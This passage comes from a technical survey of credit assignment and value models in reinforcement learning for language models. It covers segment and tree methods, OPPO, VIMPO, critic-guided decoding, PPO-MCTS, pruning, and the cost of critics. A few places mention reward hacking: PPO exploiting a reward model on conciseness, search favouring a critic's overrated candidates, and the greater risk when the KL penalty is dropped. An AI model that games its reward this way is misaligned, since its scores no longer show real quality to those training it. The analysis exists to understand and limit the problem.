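The simplest way to save computation is to reduce $n$. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates values only at the boundaries of longer segments. SPO-chain, its version for short responses, uses the policy's token probabilities to place the boundaries. A token is a cutpoint if the policy gave it a probability below a threshold, so the response could plausibly have gone another way there. Each segment contains the same number of cutpoints, so the method doesn't sample continuations within stretches of predictable text, where the value can hardly change.

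SPO-chain then gives the segment's credit only to its cutpoints and masks out the other tokens, which makes sense because highly predictable tokens have advantages close to zero. But the mask also biases the gradient. A baseline averages out of the gradient only if all possible next tokens count, and the mask drops the likely ones. A rare token that follows a good move in the same segment can then gain probability because of that earlier move.

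On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, the version with a boundary every five cutpoints and nine continuations at each boundary gave these results:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 |
| GRPO with the probability mask | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain without the mask | 55.0 |
| SPO-chain | 56.7 |

The mask alone gives most of the 11-point gain over GRPO and needs no extra sampling. Adding segment credit gives another 3.1 points. Placing a boundary every two cutpoints did slightly better than every five, and every 100 did much worse, so most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions of a response. SPO-chain also beat VinePPO while spending less time on generation. It used fewer continuations than a variant with three segments per response, which, by the formula, needs 18 response lengths of extra text.

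### Trees with shared prefixes

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations after computing the values, whereas tree-based methods also train on theirs. The policy generates some text, branches into several continuations, and may branch again. Each complete path from the prompt to an ending is a response with its own reward, and a prefix shared by several responses is generated only once.

SPO-tree, the version of SPO for long responses, branches at fixed token counts. Six segments start from the prompt, each continues in six ways, and each of those continues in six more, which gives 216 responses. A final segment's value is the reward of the response it completes, and an earlier segment's value is the average of its children's values. A segment's credit is its value minus the average value of the six segments that share its parent, including itself.

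*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches where the policy was most uncertain. For each prompt it writes six responses, finds the two least probable tokens in each (excluding those near the end), and writes two new continuations from just before each of these tokens. Each tree then has five endings, and the prompt has 30. The value of a segment is the share of endings below it that are correct. Its credit has a global part, its value minus the average of all 30 rewards, and a local part, its value minus its parent's value. TreeRL adds the two and divides the sum by the square root of the number of endings below the segment, since training would otherwise count shared text many times.

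A small tree shows how both rules work. The policy writes two openings, A and B. Each opening has two continuations, and each continuation has two endings. The four endings below A have rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and the four below B have rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, so the average reward is 0.5.

| Segment | Rewards below it | Value | SPO-tree credit | TreeRL credit | TreeRL credit after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
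| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| First continuation of A | 1, 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.53 |
| Second continuation of A | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Its successful ending | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Its failed ending | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Group credit for A's tokens would also average +0.25 over these four responses, but independent responses would seldom share A. The tree also credits A separately from its second continuation, which lost part of A's lead. TreeRL's global part also credits A's first continuation for the lead A already had. This adds noise but no systematic error, because that lead doesn't depend on the continuation's tokens.

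TreeRL's values are biased because it branches where the policy wrote an improbable token, and three of a tree's five endings contain the improbable token at the earlier branching point. Suppose the policy writes that token 10% of the time, then succeeds 20% of the time after it and 70% of the time otherwise. The prefix's true value is 0.65, but the expected share of correct endings is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.38$. The text before the branching point therefore gets too low a value because of a rare mistake that came after it. SPO-tree avoids this bias because it samples all siblings afresh.

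### What trees save and gain

Trees save a lot of text only if they branch late. If each of SPO-tree's three layers covered a third of a response, its 216 responses would take as much text as 86 separate responses. But on GSM8K the first two layers were only 30 tokens long. With layers that short and 2,000-token responses, sharing would save less than 3% of the text, and the credit would distinguish only the first 60 tokens from the rest. Training on 216 responses to one problem can also make the policy overfit to that problem, so Guo and colleagues spread each tree over several training iterations, which means some of the text comes from an older policy.

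They compared SPO-tree with GRPO for the same training time, not the same number of tokens. The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and both methods trained with at most 4K tokens of context. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, under different length limits:

| Limit during the test | Untrained | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
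| 4K tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 (four problems) when the policy has enough tokens to finish its answers. The policy mainly learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but is little evidence that finer credit helped it solve harder problems.

The TreeRL comparison is closer to an equal token budget. Its 30 responses per prompt use about as much generated text as 16 independent ones, with these average scores on six mathematics and programming benchmarks:

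| Model | Before reinforcement learning | 16 independent responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

The gains of 1.3 to 2.9 points are consistent across models, though on GLM4 TreeRL did worse on two of the six benchmarks. Hou, Hu and colleagues note that TreeRL trains on 480 responses per update and the independent version on 256. Generation takes the same amount of computation for both, but TreeRL uses more for training. The larger batch could account for some of the gain.

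*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes Tree-GRPO, which branches only between complete agent steps, at randomly chosen points. At each branching point it compares the average rewards of the sibling branches, and the policy learns to prefer the better one. Branching is harder for agents than for mathematics because the training system also has to restore the environment. Rereading the earlier text doesn't undo an agent's file edits or the effects of a request it sent to a server.

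### OPPO and the known answer

Estimating values from a tree still requires several responses that share a prefix. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces oracle-prompted policy optimization, which estimates a value at every token without generating any extra text. It uses the same log-odds identity as TPPO, but it takes each token's probabilities in successes and failures from a language model instead of training a critic.

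To do so, it makes two approximations. It takes the probability of a token in successful responses to be the probability that a scoring model gives it after seeing the correct answer $y^*$ in the prompt. For failed responses, it uses the same model's probability without the answer. With $\hat\pi$ for the scoring model, the update is

$$\log \hat\lambda_t = \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, y^*) - \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \text{logit}\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) = \text{logit}\,\hat V(s_t) + \log\hat\lambda_t$$

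If $k$ of the $G$ responses to the prompt succeed, the starting value is $(k+1)/(G+2)$. The credit for a token is the resulting change in $\hat V$, which for small updates is about $\hat V(1-\hat V)\log\hat\lambda_t$. Credit therefore shrinks when the estimate is close to 0 or 1. The scoring model can be the policy itself or a larger frozen model.

The second approximation understates the size of the changes. In the running example, the wrong sign appears 25% of the time overall and 3.6% of the time in successful responses, so the ratio $\hat\lambda_t$ is 0.143. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the value of 0.7 by this ratio gives 0.1, the true value after the error. OPPO instead multiplies the odds by 0.143, which gives 0.25. The right sign should raise the value to 0.9, but OPPO's estimate reaches only 0.75. Averaged over how often the policy writes each sign, the estimate falls by 0.075, although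 the true value doesn't change on average. The logarithm of the ratio averages zero or less over the tokens the policy might write, so the estimates tend to drift downwards over a long response.

The first approximation can fail more seriously, because a model that is given the answer favours text that resembles it, whether or not the reasoning is sound. A wrong solution may then receive positive credit for mentioning the right number. OPPO guards against this with direction anchoring, which keeps only the size of each token's credit and takes the sign from the response's group credit. Without anchoring, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%, and the training reward declined after about step 150.

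Anchoring can make the update favour a bad token over a good one, even when the values are exact. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.9. The policy writes a good token 90% of the time, which raises the value to 0.922, and a bad token otherwise, which lowers it to 0.7. The bad token's credit has size 0.2. It is positive in the 70% of cases that still succeed and negative in the rest, so it averages +0.08. The good token's credit averages about +0.02. This problem arises when the policy usually recovers from its mistakes, so it should grow as the policy improves.

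In the experiments, two models of about 4 billion parameters trained on 40,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 60.5% accuracy on seven benchmarks with GRPO, 63.2% with OPPO using the policy as scorer, and 64.3% with OPPO using a 32-billion-parameter scorer. It averaged 61.9% with SDPO, a related method that uses the same ratios without accumulating them into a value. Removing the accumulation from OPPO lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy by 2.7 points. Li, Miao and colleagues found that each training step took 35% longer with the policy as scorer and 95% longer with the larger scorer. OPPO needs a known answer to put in the prompt, so it doesn't apply directly to proofs or open-ended writing.

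### VIMPO and the reference policy

VIMPO (value-implicit policy optimization), from Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, needs no answer in the prompt. It derives values from how far the policy has moved from the frozen reference policy. The derivation assumes a policy $\pi^*$ that, at every prefix, makes the best trade between expected reward and a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Such a policy has the form

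$$\pi^*(a \mid s_t) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}{Z(s_t)}\, e^{Q(s_t, a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q - \beta\log Z$. Averaging both sides over the policy's tokens gives $\beta\,\text{KL} = V - \beta\log Z$, and subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$A(s_t, a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\text{KL}(s_t)$$

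For this ideal policy, a token's advantage is the extent to which training has raised its probability, minus the average of that quantity over the tokens the policy might write. VIMPO applies the formula to the policy it is training, although that policy isn't optimal. Each update combines a value loss with PPO's loss, which uses the implied advantages as token credit. The value loss is the squared gap between the sum of the implied advantages and $R - \bar R$, because true advantages add up to the reward minus the value of the prompt. Here $\bar R$, the group's mean reward, serves as the estimate of the prompt's value.

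The reward enters only through the value loss, whose gradient is the gap multiplied by $\beta\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, so every token in a response gets the same weight. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so all implied advantages are zero and the gradient of the value loss is exactly the group policy gradient, scaled by $\beta$. Differences between tokens appear later, as tokens that are common in successful responses gain probability. The PPO loss then raises their probability further, and it would do the same for a token that had gained probability by accident.

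The implied values are also unlikely to match the true ones. With $\beta = 0.0005$, a response whose reward is 0.5 above the group mean satisfies the value loss only if its log-ratios exceed the KL terms by a total of 1,000, an average of 0.25 per token in a 4,000-token response. The method normalizes the advantages before the PPO update, so it uses only their relative sizes.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 54,400 mathematics problems. VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four benchmarks and GRPO 37.4%, with the largest gap on AIME 2025 (20.8% against 17.6%). When they flipped a quarter of the right-or-wrong rewards and stopped after 200 steps, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. Using the value loss alone slowed learning, so the PPO loss helps. They ran each setting once, and they tuned VIMPO's two coefficients but ran GRPO with shared settings, so a two-point lead is weak evidence. They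 did not compare VIMPO with PPO or any other method that trains a critic. VIMPO also needs the reference model in memory and the full next-token distributions of both models at every position, and they expect this overhead to become significant for larger models and longer responses.

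## Using a trained value model to guide decoding

Developers usually discard the critic when PPO training ends. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) argue that it is still useful during decoding. A critic can score partial responses, which a reward model isn't trained to do, so the decoder can use it to compare several continuations before choosing one.

### Reweighting the next token

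The simplest way to use a critic at this stage is to multiply the probability of each candidate token by an exponential of its value, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a \mid s_t) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)\, e^{\beta Q(s_t, a)}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_t)\, e^{\beta Q(s_t, a')}}$$

The critic supplies $Q(s_t, a)$ by predicting the value of the prefix with $a$ appended. The strength $\beta$ is a setting that developers can change at any time without retraining, and $\beta = 0$ leaves the policy as it was. Here is the calculation for three candidates at $\beta = 5$:

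| Token | Policy's probability | Value | $e^{5 \times \text{value}}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 20.09 | 6.03 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.18 | 1.22 | 0.14 |

The expected value rises from 0.35 to 0.51. Adding the same number to all three values would not change the guided probabilities, so only the critic's errors in the differences between candidates matter. Critics tend to estimate these differences poorly, as the TPPO experiments of Wang and colleagues showed. Most value differences between tokens are also tiny. If two candidates differ in value by 0.002, guidance at $\beta = 5$ changes their relative odds by 1%. Raising $\beta$ amplifies both the real differences and the critic's errors.

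### Why this gives only one step of improvement

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) proves that, at each prefix, this formula maximizes the expected advantage of the next token, multiplied by $\beta$, minus the KL divergence from the frozen policy. The values in this objective assume that the frozen policy writes everything after the next token, but a guided decoder also guides those later tokens.

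Suppose the policy can open with A, which leads to success 50% of the time whatever it writes next, or with B. After B, 40% of the time the policy writes a continuation with a 0.9 chance of success, and otherwise it writes one with a 0.1 chance, so B's value is 0.42. A decoder that always picks the higher value chooses A and succeeds half the time. If it had chosen B, it could have used the critic to pick the continuation with a 0.9 chance of success. To discover that B is better, developers would have to train a new critic on the guided decoder's responses, and then repeat the process.

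Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, restate the classical result that a single step of policy improvement, always choosing the action with the highest true value, gives a policy at least as good as the original from every state. They also prove that a decoder that makes some mistakes is still at least as good as the original policy under a weaker condition, that its choices have a non-negative advantage on average over the states it reaches.

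If the KL limit applies to whole responses, as it does in most training on human preferences, the same formula is in general only an approximation. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the solution to that problem. The exact solution replaces $e^{\beta Q}$ with the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over the frozen policy's continuations. For a reward of 0 or 1, this average is $1 - Q + Q e^{\beta}$. At $\beta = 5$, the exact solution gives the three tokens in the table probabilities of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.14. Token A keeps more of its probability than under the approximation because the exact rule accounts for later guidance, which can steer towards the 20% of its continuations that succeed. The two rules agree when $\beta$ is small.

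### PPO-MCTS

Liu and colleagues go beyond the next token by looking several tokens ahead. Their method, PPO-MCTS, combines PPO's policy and critic with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the kind of search that AlphaGo used to play Go. Before writing each token, the decoder builds a tree of possible continuations by running $S$ simulations. Each simulation has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Start at the current prefix and move down the tree until reaching a prefix that the search has not yet explored. At each prefix $s$, choose the token $a$ with the highest $Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{N(s)}/(1 + N(s'))$, where $N$ counts visits, $s'$ is the prefix after adding $a$, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term favours tokens that the policy finds likely but the search has rarely tried.
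2. **Expansion.** Add the policy's $k$ most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluation.** Ask the critic for the value of the new prefix. This prediction also becomes the starting $Q$ of each new branch. If the response is complete, use its reward instead, or the critic's prediction when no reward model is available.
4. **Backup.** Return along the path to the current prefix, adding one to each visit count and updating the average values. $Q(s,a)$ includes PPO's KL penalty for the token $a$.

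After the last simulation, the decoder samples the next token with probabilities based on the visit counts, or takes the most visited one. It then searches again from the longer prefix and can reuse the part of the tree below the chosen token.

This example uses the three tokens from the table, with $c = 1$ and no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.35 for the current prefix, so all three branches start with that value. The first simulation tries A, the most likely token under the policy, and the critic predicts 0.2. In the second, B scores 0.77 against 0.62 for A, so the search tries B and the critic predicts 0.6. The third simulation returns to B and explores what might follow it. B now has two visits, A has one and C has none, so a decoder that picks the most visited token outputs B.

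The experiments used small policies and short texts. The sentiment and toxicity tests used GPT-2 large and generated at most 20 tokens, and the chatbot was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that generated up to 256 tokens.

| Task | Measure | Sampling from the PPO policy | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative prompt positively | Success rate | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Continue a positive prompt negatively | Success rate | 65.3% | 91.1% |
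| Avoid toxic text | Highest toxicity in 25 samples (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Write background knowledge for a question | Accuracy of the model that answers | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Helpful and harmless chat | Reward | 1.718 | 1.753 |

The sentiment gains are large, and the last two are small. The chatbot's win rate among human judges was 5 points higher. Liu and colleagues report that steering sentiment preserved the text's other qualities, but the human comparisons only partly support this. Raters more often chose the PPO-MCTS text for having the desired sentiment (49% against 27% for positive text), but they more often chose the plain PPO text for relevance to the prompt (44% against 37% for positive text and 50% against 30% for negative text).

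### What the critic and the search each contribute

One ablation replaced the critic with the reward model. Success at positive steering fell from 86.72% to 81.00%, and the text became less fluent. This supports using the critic, but the reward model still achieved most of the gain over plain sampling, perhaps because a sentiment classifier works well on fragments of text. In the chatbot task, the same replacement lowered the reward to 1.700, slightly below plain sampling. The critic had scored slightly above plain sampling because it was trained on partial text.

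Another variant dropped the tree search and sampled from the policy's most likely tokens based on the critic's predictions alone. It reached only 62.5% on positive steering with much less fluent text, and the chatbot's reward fell to 0.895. This doesn't test the reweighting formula, because the variant ignored the policy's probabilities for those tokens when choosing among them.

Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ complete responses and keeps the best. When the critic chose among 50 responses, the success rate was 51.5%, no better than taking one at random. Liu and colleagues note that PPO doesn't train the critic to match the reward of a finished text, which may explain this result. When the reward model chose instead, the success rate was 72.2%. PPO-MCTS beat this stronger baseline by 14.6 points with roughly twice the computation.

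Each simulation runs the policy and the critic once, so with $S$ simulations per token and two models of the same size, PPO-MCTS is $2S$ times slower than plain sampling, before any savings from reusing parts of the tree. The sentiment runs used $S = 50$, which makes them 100 times slower by this estimate. Fewer simulations gave a smaller gain. The success rate was 79.0% with 10 simulations, 82.9% with 20 and 86.7% with 50, with the number of branches kept equal to the number of simulations.

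Training PPO for longer is an alternative to search that adds no computation during generation. With nine times as many further steps, the policy reached 86.3% without search, about the same as PPO-MCTS, but its text was less fluent. Adding search to a policy trained for four times as many further steps gave 96.2%, so the critic was still useful after longer training.

### Value functions trained for decoding alone

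Developers can train a critic for decoding without PPO by freezing a language model, sampling its responses and training a value function on them. This avoids critic lag, because the policy never changes. Han and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results partly to the difficulty of training a critic while the policy is changing.

Mudgal and colleagues call their version of this network a prefix scorer and train it in two ways. The first uses the reward of the complete response as the target at every prefix. The second uses the average of the scorer's own predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. This bootstrapped method can learn from responses written by any model, but it needs the frozen model's probabilities during training. Scorers for different rewards can be combined at generation time, and a scorer trained with one base model also worked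 with another.

Their method can also score blocks of $M$ tokens. The model writes $K$ candidate blocks, the scorer picks the best, and generation resumes from there. Mudgal and colleagues report that this reaches the same reward as best-of-$K$ over whole responses with up to ten times fewer candidates. The user also sees the first text after $M$ tokens instead of waiting for $K$ complete responses.

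Han and colleagues' value-augmented sampling applies the reweighting formula to the $k$ most probable tokens and gives all other tokens the average value of those $k$. If processing a token takes $m$ operations in the language model and $n$ in the value model, the computation per generated token is proportional to $m + kn$, compared with $N(m + n)$ for best-of-$N$. With $k = 20$ and a value model a tenth the size of the language model, value-augmented sampling takes 3 times as many operations as plain sampling, while best-of-128 with a reward model of the same size as the value model takes about 141 times as many.

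When GPT-4 judged summaries on three qualities, value-augmented sampling won on average 60.1% of comparisons against PPO, 57.0% against PPO with tree search at the same number of operations, and 49.1% against best-of-128. On conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward than value-augmented sampling but lost the GPT-4 comparison, which suggests that PPO had exploited the reward model.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) trains a model to predict at every step whether the final answer will be right. Like a critic trained on observed rewards, it needs no labels for single steps. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) argues that one observed outcome doesn't represent a prefix's value, so it only requires the predictions over a response to match its reward in aggregate. But a single outcome is still a correct estimate of that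 value on average, and the looser requirement leaves each prediction less constrained.

### Searching long reasoning in blocks

Token-by-token search is impractical for responses of 10,000 tokens. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses blocks of 4,096 tokens, and it provides one of the best-documented comparisons with methods that generate a similar amount of text.

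The value model's training data started from 14 partial solutions to each mathematics problem, written by models of four sizes. Each solution was cut at four random points, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model finished it from each point. Filtering left 2.5 million examples. The value model, which is the same size, learned to predict at every token whether the solution would end up correct, wrong or unfinished.

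With a budget of $N$, the search keeps $N/2$ partial solutions. It writes two further blocks for each and retains the one with the higher predicted value. The finished solutions vote on the answer, with votes weighted by the value model's final predictions. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems:

| Generator | Budget | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no search | Value-guided search |
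|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5 | – | 56.4 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6 | – | 61.0 |

Weighting the votes, which requires no search, accounts for 3.5 points of the 6-point gain in the first row. Choosing between blocks adds the other 2.5 points, and this advantage appears on all four problem sets. Choosing blocks at random, with the same weighted vote at the end, also did worse than choosing them with the value model.

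The budget counts generated text but not scoring, which Wang and colleagues estimate takes far less than 1% of the generator's operations. That looks too low, because the value model has to read every block and, by the count used for GenAC, reading a token takes as many operations as generating one. If the generator were the same size as the value model, scoring would roughly double the operations, although reading runs much faster than generating. For the 14-billion-parameter generator, scoring would add about a tenth. Weighted voting needs the same scoring, so 43.2 versus 45.7 is the fairest comparison at equal compute.

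Part of the benefit may come from finishing within the token limit. The value model treats an unfinished solution as a failure, and up to half of the small generator's responses hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 without guidance.

Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found 4,096 best at every budget they tested. Shorter blocks gave finer control but lowered accuracy, probably because the true value changes too little over a short stretch, as with AC2's shorter chunks.

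### Pruning and early stopping

Instead of branching, a decoder can start many responses and abandon the ones that look unpromising. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces STOP, which starts 64 responses, pauses them at 2,048 tokens, scores each and finishes the best eight. The scorer is a small addition to the frozen generator: special tokens that the generator processes after the prefix, a lightweight adapter active only for those tokens, and an output that gives one probability. The scorer reuses what the generator has already computed for the prefix, so scoring takes little extra computation. The training labels come from sampling about 32 continuations of each prefix.

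Bi and colleagues compared STOP with three other kinds of signal. The table shows the average accuracy of the surviving responses on AIME 2025 and the tokens used per problem:

| Pruning signal | 1.5-billion model | 20-billion model | Tokens, 20-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 22.8 | 71.0 | 673,000 |
| Rules about the text, such as similarity | 24.2 | 69.2 | 205,000 |
| A separate trained judge | 24.2 | 69.2 | 312,000 |
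| The generator's own confidence | 23.8 | 70.8 | 198,000 |
| STOP | 26.7 | 75.4 | 191,000 |

The token savings are almost no evidence of the signal's quality. The larger model averages about 10,500 tokens per response, so finishing eight randomly chosen responses and stopping the other 56 at 2,048 tokens would use about 199,000 tokens. Random pruning would also leave the average accuracy unchanged, so the first three signals were no better than chance on the larger model, and only STOP kept a noticeably better set of responses. In a separate test at equal token budgets, which kept half of the responses, STOP raised the larger model's majority-vote accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%, a gain of less than two of the 30 problems.

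Simpler signals can sometimes guide decoding. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) trains a small classifier on how the generator's hidden states change over the first 2,000 tokens. Continuing only the responses the classifier favours matched majority voting with less than half the computation. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) instead applies a process reward model partway through generation to judge individual reasoning steps.

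A decoder can also use value predictions to determine when to stop generating a single response. *Re-FORC* (2025) predicts how much more reasoning would improve the reward and stops when the expected improvement no longer justifies the computation. On four mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched the accuracy of a baseline that directly controls reasoning length while using 26% less computation on average.

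### Search exploits the critic's errors

A decoder that picks the highest-scoring candidate favors candidates that the critic overrates. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that this problem grows with the number of candidates. Small random errors mostly waste search, but consistent ones can make more search harmful. Suppose one continuation in a hundred contains a confident mistake that the critic rates at 0.9 although its true value is 0.1, and nothing else scores above 0.8. The decoder picks such a continuation 4% of the time with 4 candidates and 47% of the time with 64. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes this pattern as inverse scaling, where a wider search lowers performance.

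Value-guided search reports a milder example, in which the value model gave 0.337 to a block with a critical algebra error early on. It gave lower values to less subtle failures.

The clearest negative result is *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), which tested several tree searches guided by a process reward model. None beat best-of-$N$, though they generated considerably more text. The model's scores were poor estimates of the probability of success and became less reliable deeper into the reasoning. Methods that relied most on intermediate scores did worst, while the tree search with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions. This is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose value model learned from long reasoning, because they also gained little from search when they used process reward models from other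 work.

In PPO-MCTS, the KL penalty in $Q$ limits this kind of exploitation by lowering the scores of tokens that are unlikely under the original model (the reference policy). Computing the penalty requires that model at generation time. Liu and colleagues describe a version without the penalty for when the reference policy isn't available, but warn that omitting it increases the risk of reward hacking.

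### Which critics can be reused

Using a critic with a policy other than the one it trained with creates the same kind of mismatch as critic lag. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained their value model on completions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It still helped the larger generators, but the gain over majority voting shrank from 6 points to 1.4 at 14 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, the guided 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0% for majority voting. The same value model also improved a 1.5-billion-parameter policy after PPO training, so it can still help after a moderate change in the policy.

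Some choices that help training also make a critic useless for decoding. A critic that learned to rely on the reference answer lacks that input when the answer is unknown. SPPO's critic predicts one value per prompt, so it gives every continuation the same score. A token-level critic that worked well as a baseline may still give continuations values too similar to rank them.

Training with GRPO or on preference pairs does not produce a critic. Developers can train a value model afterwards, as value-guided search does, or ask another language model to choose among candidates. Bhandari and colleagues test the second approach on command-line tasks. At each turn, one model proposes four or eight actions, a second model picks one, and only that action runs. The system therefore never has to restore an earlier state of the environment, as a tree search would. Success improved by 5 to 10%, but the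 selecting models were stronger agents than the ones they guided. On their own, the selecting models solved 82% and 88% of the tasks, while the proposing models solved 47% and 73%. Using the stronger model alone might have been simpler, and Bhandari and colleagues regard the method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical approach because of the extra computation.

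## Whether critics justify their memory and compute cost

A critic used only for training must improve policy updates enough to justify its memory and compute, while a group baseline may need more responses to reach the same result. The comparison depends on how much memory and compute the critic adds per response and how many fewer responses training needs with it.

### Memory

Li and colleagues, who reused a frozen critic as a reward, count 16 bytes for each parameter trained in mixed precision with Adam, the usual optimizer. The working weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, while a full-precision copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages take 4 bytes each. A frozen model needs only the 2-byte weights.

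| Critic's parameters | Frozen | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 24 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 64 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 512 GB |

These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, which take more memory as responses get longer. An H100 processor has 80 GB of memory, so a 32-billion-parameter critic needs at least seven of them even without activations. A full-size critic for a 750-billion-parameter model such as GLM-5.2 would need 12 terabytes.

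A critic needs as much memory as a policy of the same size, so removing it halves the total when the reward comes from a verifier and there is no KL penalty. When a 7-billion-parameter policy trains on preferences, the frozen reward model and reference policy add 28 GB, and removing the critic cuts the total from 252 to 140 GB. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the policy, critic, reward model and reference policy as the minimum for PPO. It trains only small adapters (LoRA) on the policy and critic, and omits full fine-tuning because of its "extreme cost".

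The critic doesn't have to stay in GPU memory throughout training. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system that can move models out of GPU memory and back. This requires fewer extra GPUs but adds transfer time, and it doesn't reduce the critic's computation.

### Computation

*ReaL* (2024) divides a PPO iteration on human preferences into six model calls: the policy generates responses, the reward model, critic and reference policy each process them, and then the policy and critic are each trained. With a verifier reward and no KL penalty, four calls remain, and GRPO needs only the policy's two. By the operation count used for GenAC, a full-size critic raises the computation per response token from 10 operations per parameter to 18.

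A critic increases measured training time by a smaller factor than it increases the operation count, because generating text is slower per operation than reading it. Li and colleagues profiled a 4-billion-parameter policy that trained on 1,024 mathematics responses per step, of up to 5,120 tokens each. A step took 582 seconds, including 160 for the policy update and 151 for the critic update. Freezing the critic reduced the step to 421 seconds and saved 9.4 GB of memory on each GPU.

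This profile understates the saving from having no critic, because the frozen critic still processed every response. By the same operation count, processing a response takes a third as much work as training on it, which suggests that removing the critic would save about 50 more seconds. On that estimate, the critic accounts for roughly a third of the step.

A critic increases compute by an even smaller factor for agents. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time, so training a critic as well added relatively little.

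| Setting | Compute with a critic, relative to the same number of responses without one |
|---|---|
| Operation count | 1.8 |
| Mathematics, up to 5,120 tokens | About 1.6, partly estimated |
| Command-line agents, 2,048 responses per update | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The agent figures exclude the processors that run the sandboxes, and including them would lower the cost factor further. AsyPPO and POISE reduce the factor by using smaller critics, while GenAC raises it. AC2 and DVPO save computation by using a critic's predictions in place of full responses or a trained critic.

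### How many responses a critic has to save

A batch of 1,024 responses takes about as much compute to generate whether it covers 1,024 prompts or 64, so sampling several responses to each prompt doesn't add compute in itself. The drawbacks of the group method are a noisy baseline and fewer prompts per batch.

The noise in the baseline is small for large groups. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, RLOO's credit has variance

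$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{G-1}\right)$$

because the mean of the other $G-1$ responses adds its own sampling error. The increase is 100% for groups of 2, 14% for groups of 8 and 7% for groups of 16. A critic that only knew how hard each prompt was could remove that 7% at most, while adding 20% to 80% to the compute. To repay its cost against large groups, it must follow the value within a response or allow the batch to cover more prompts.

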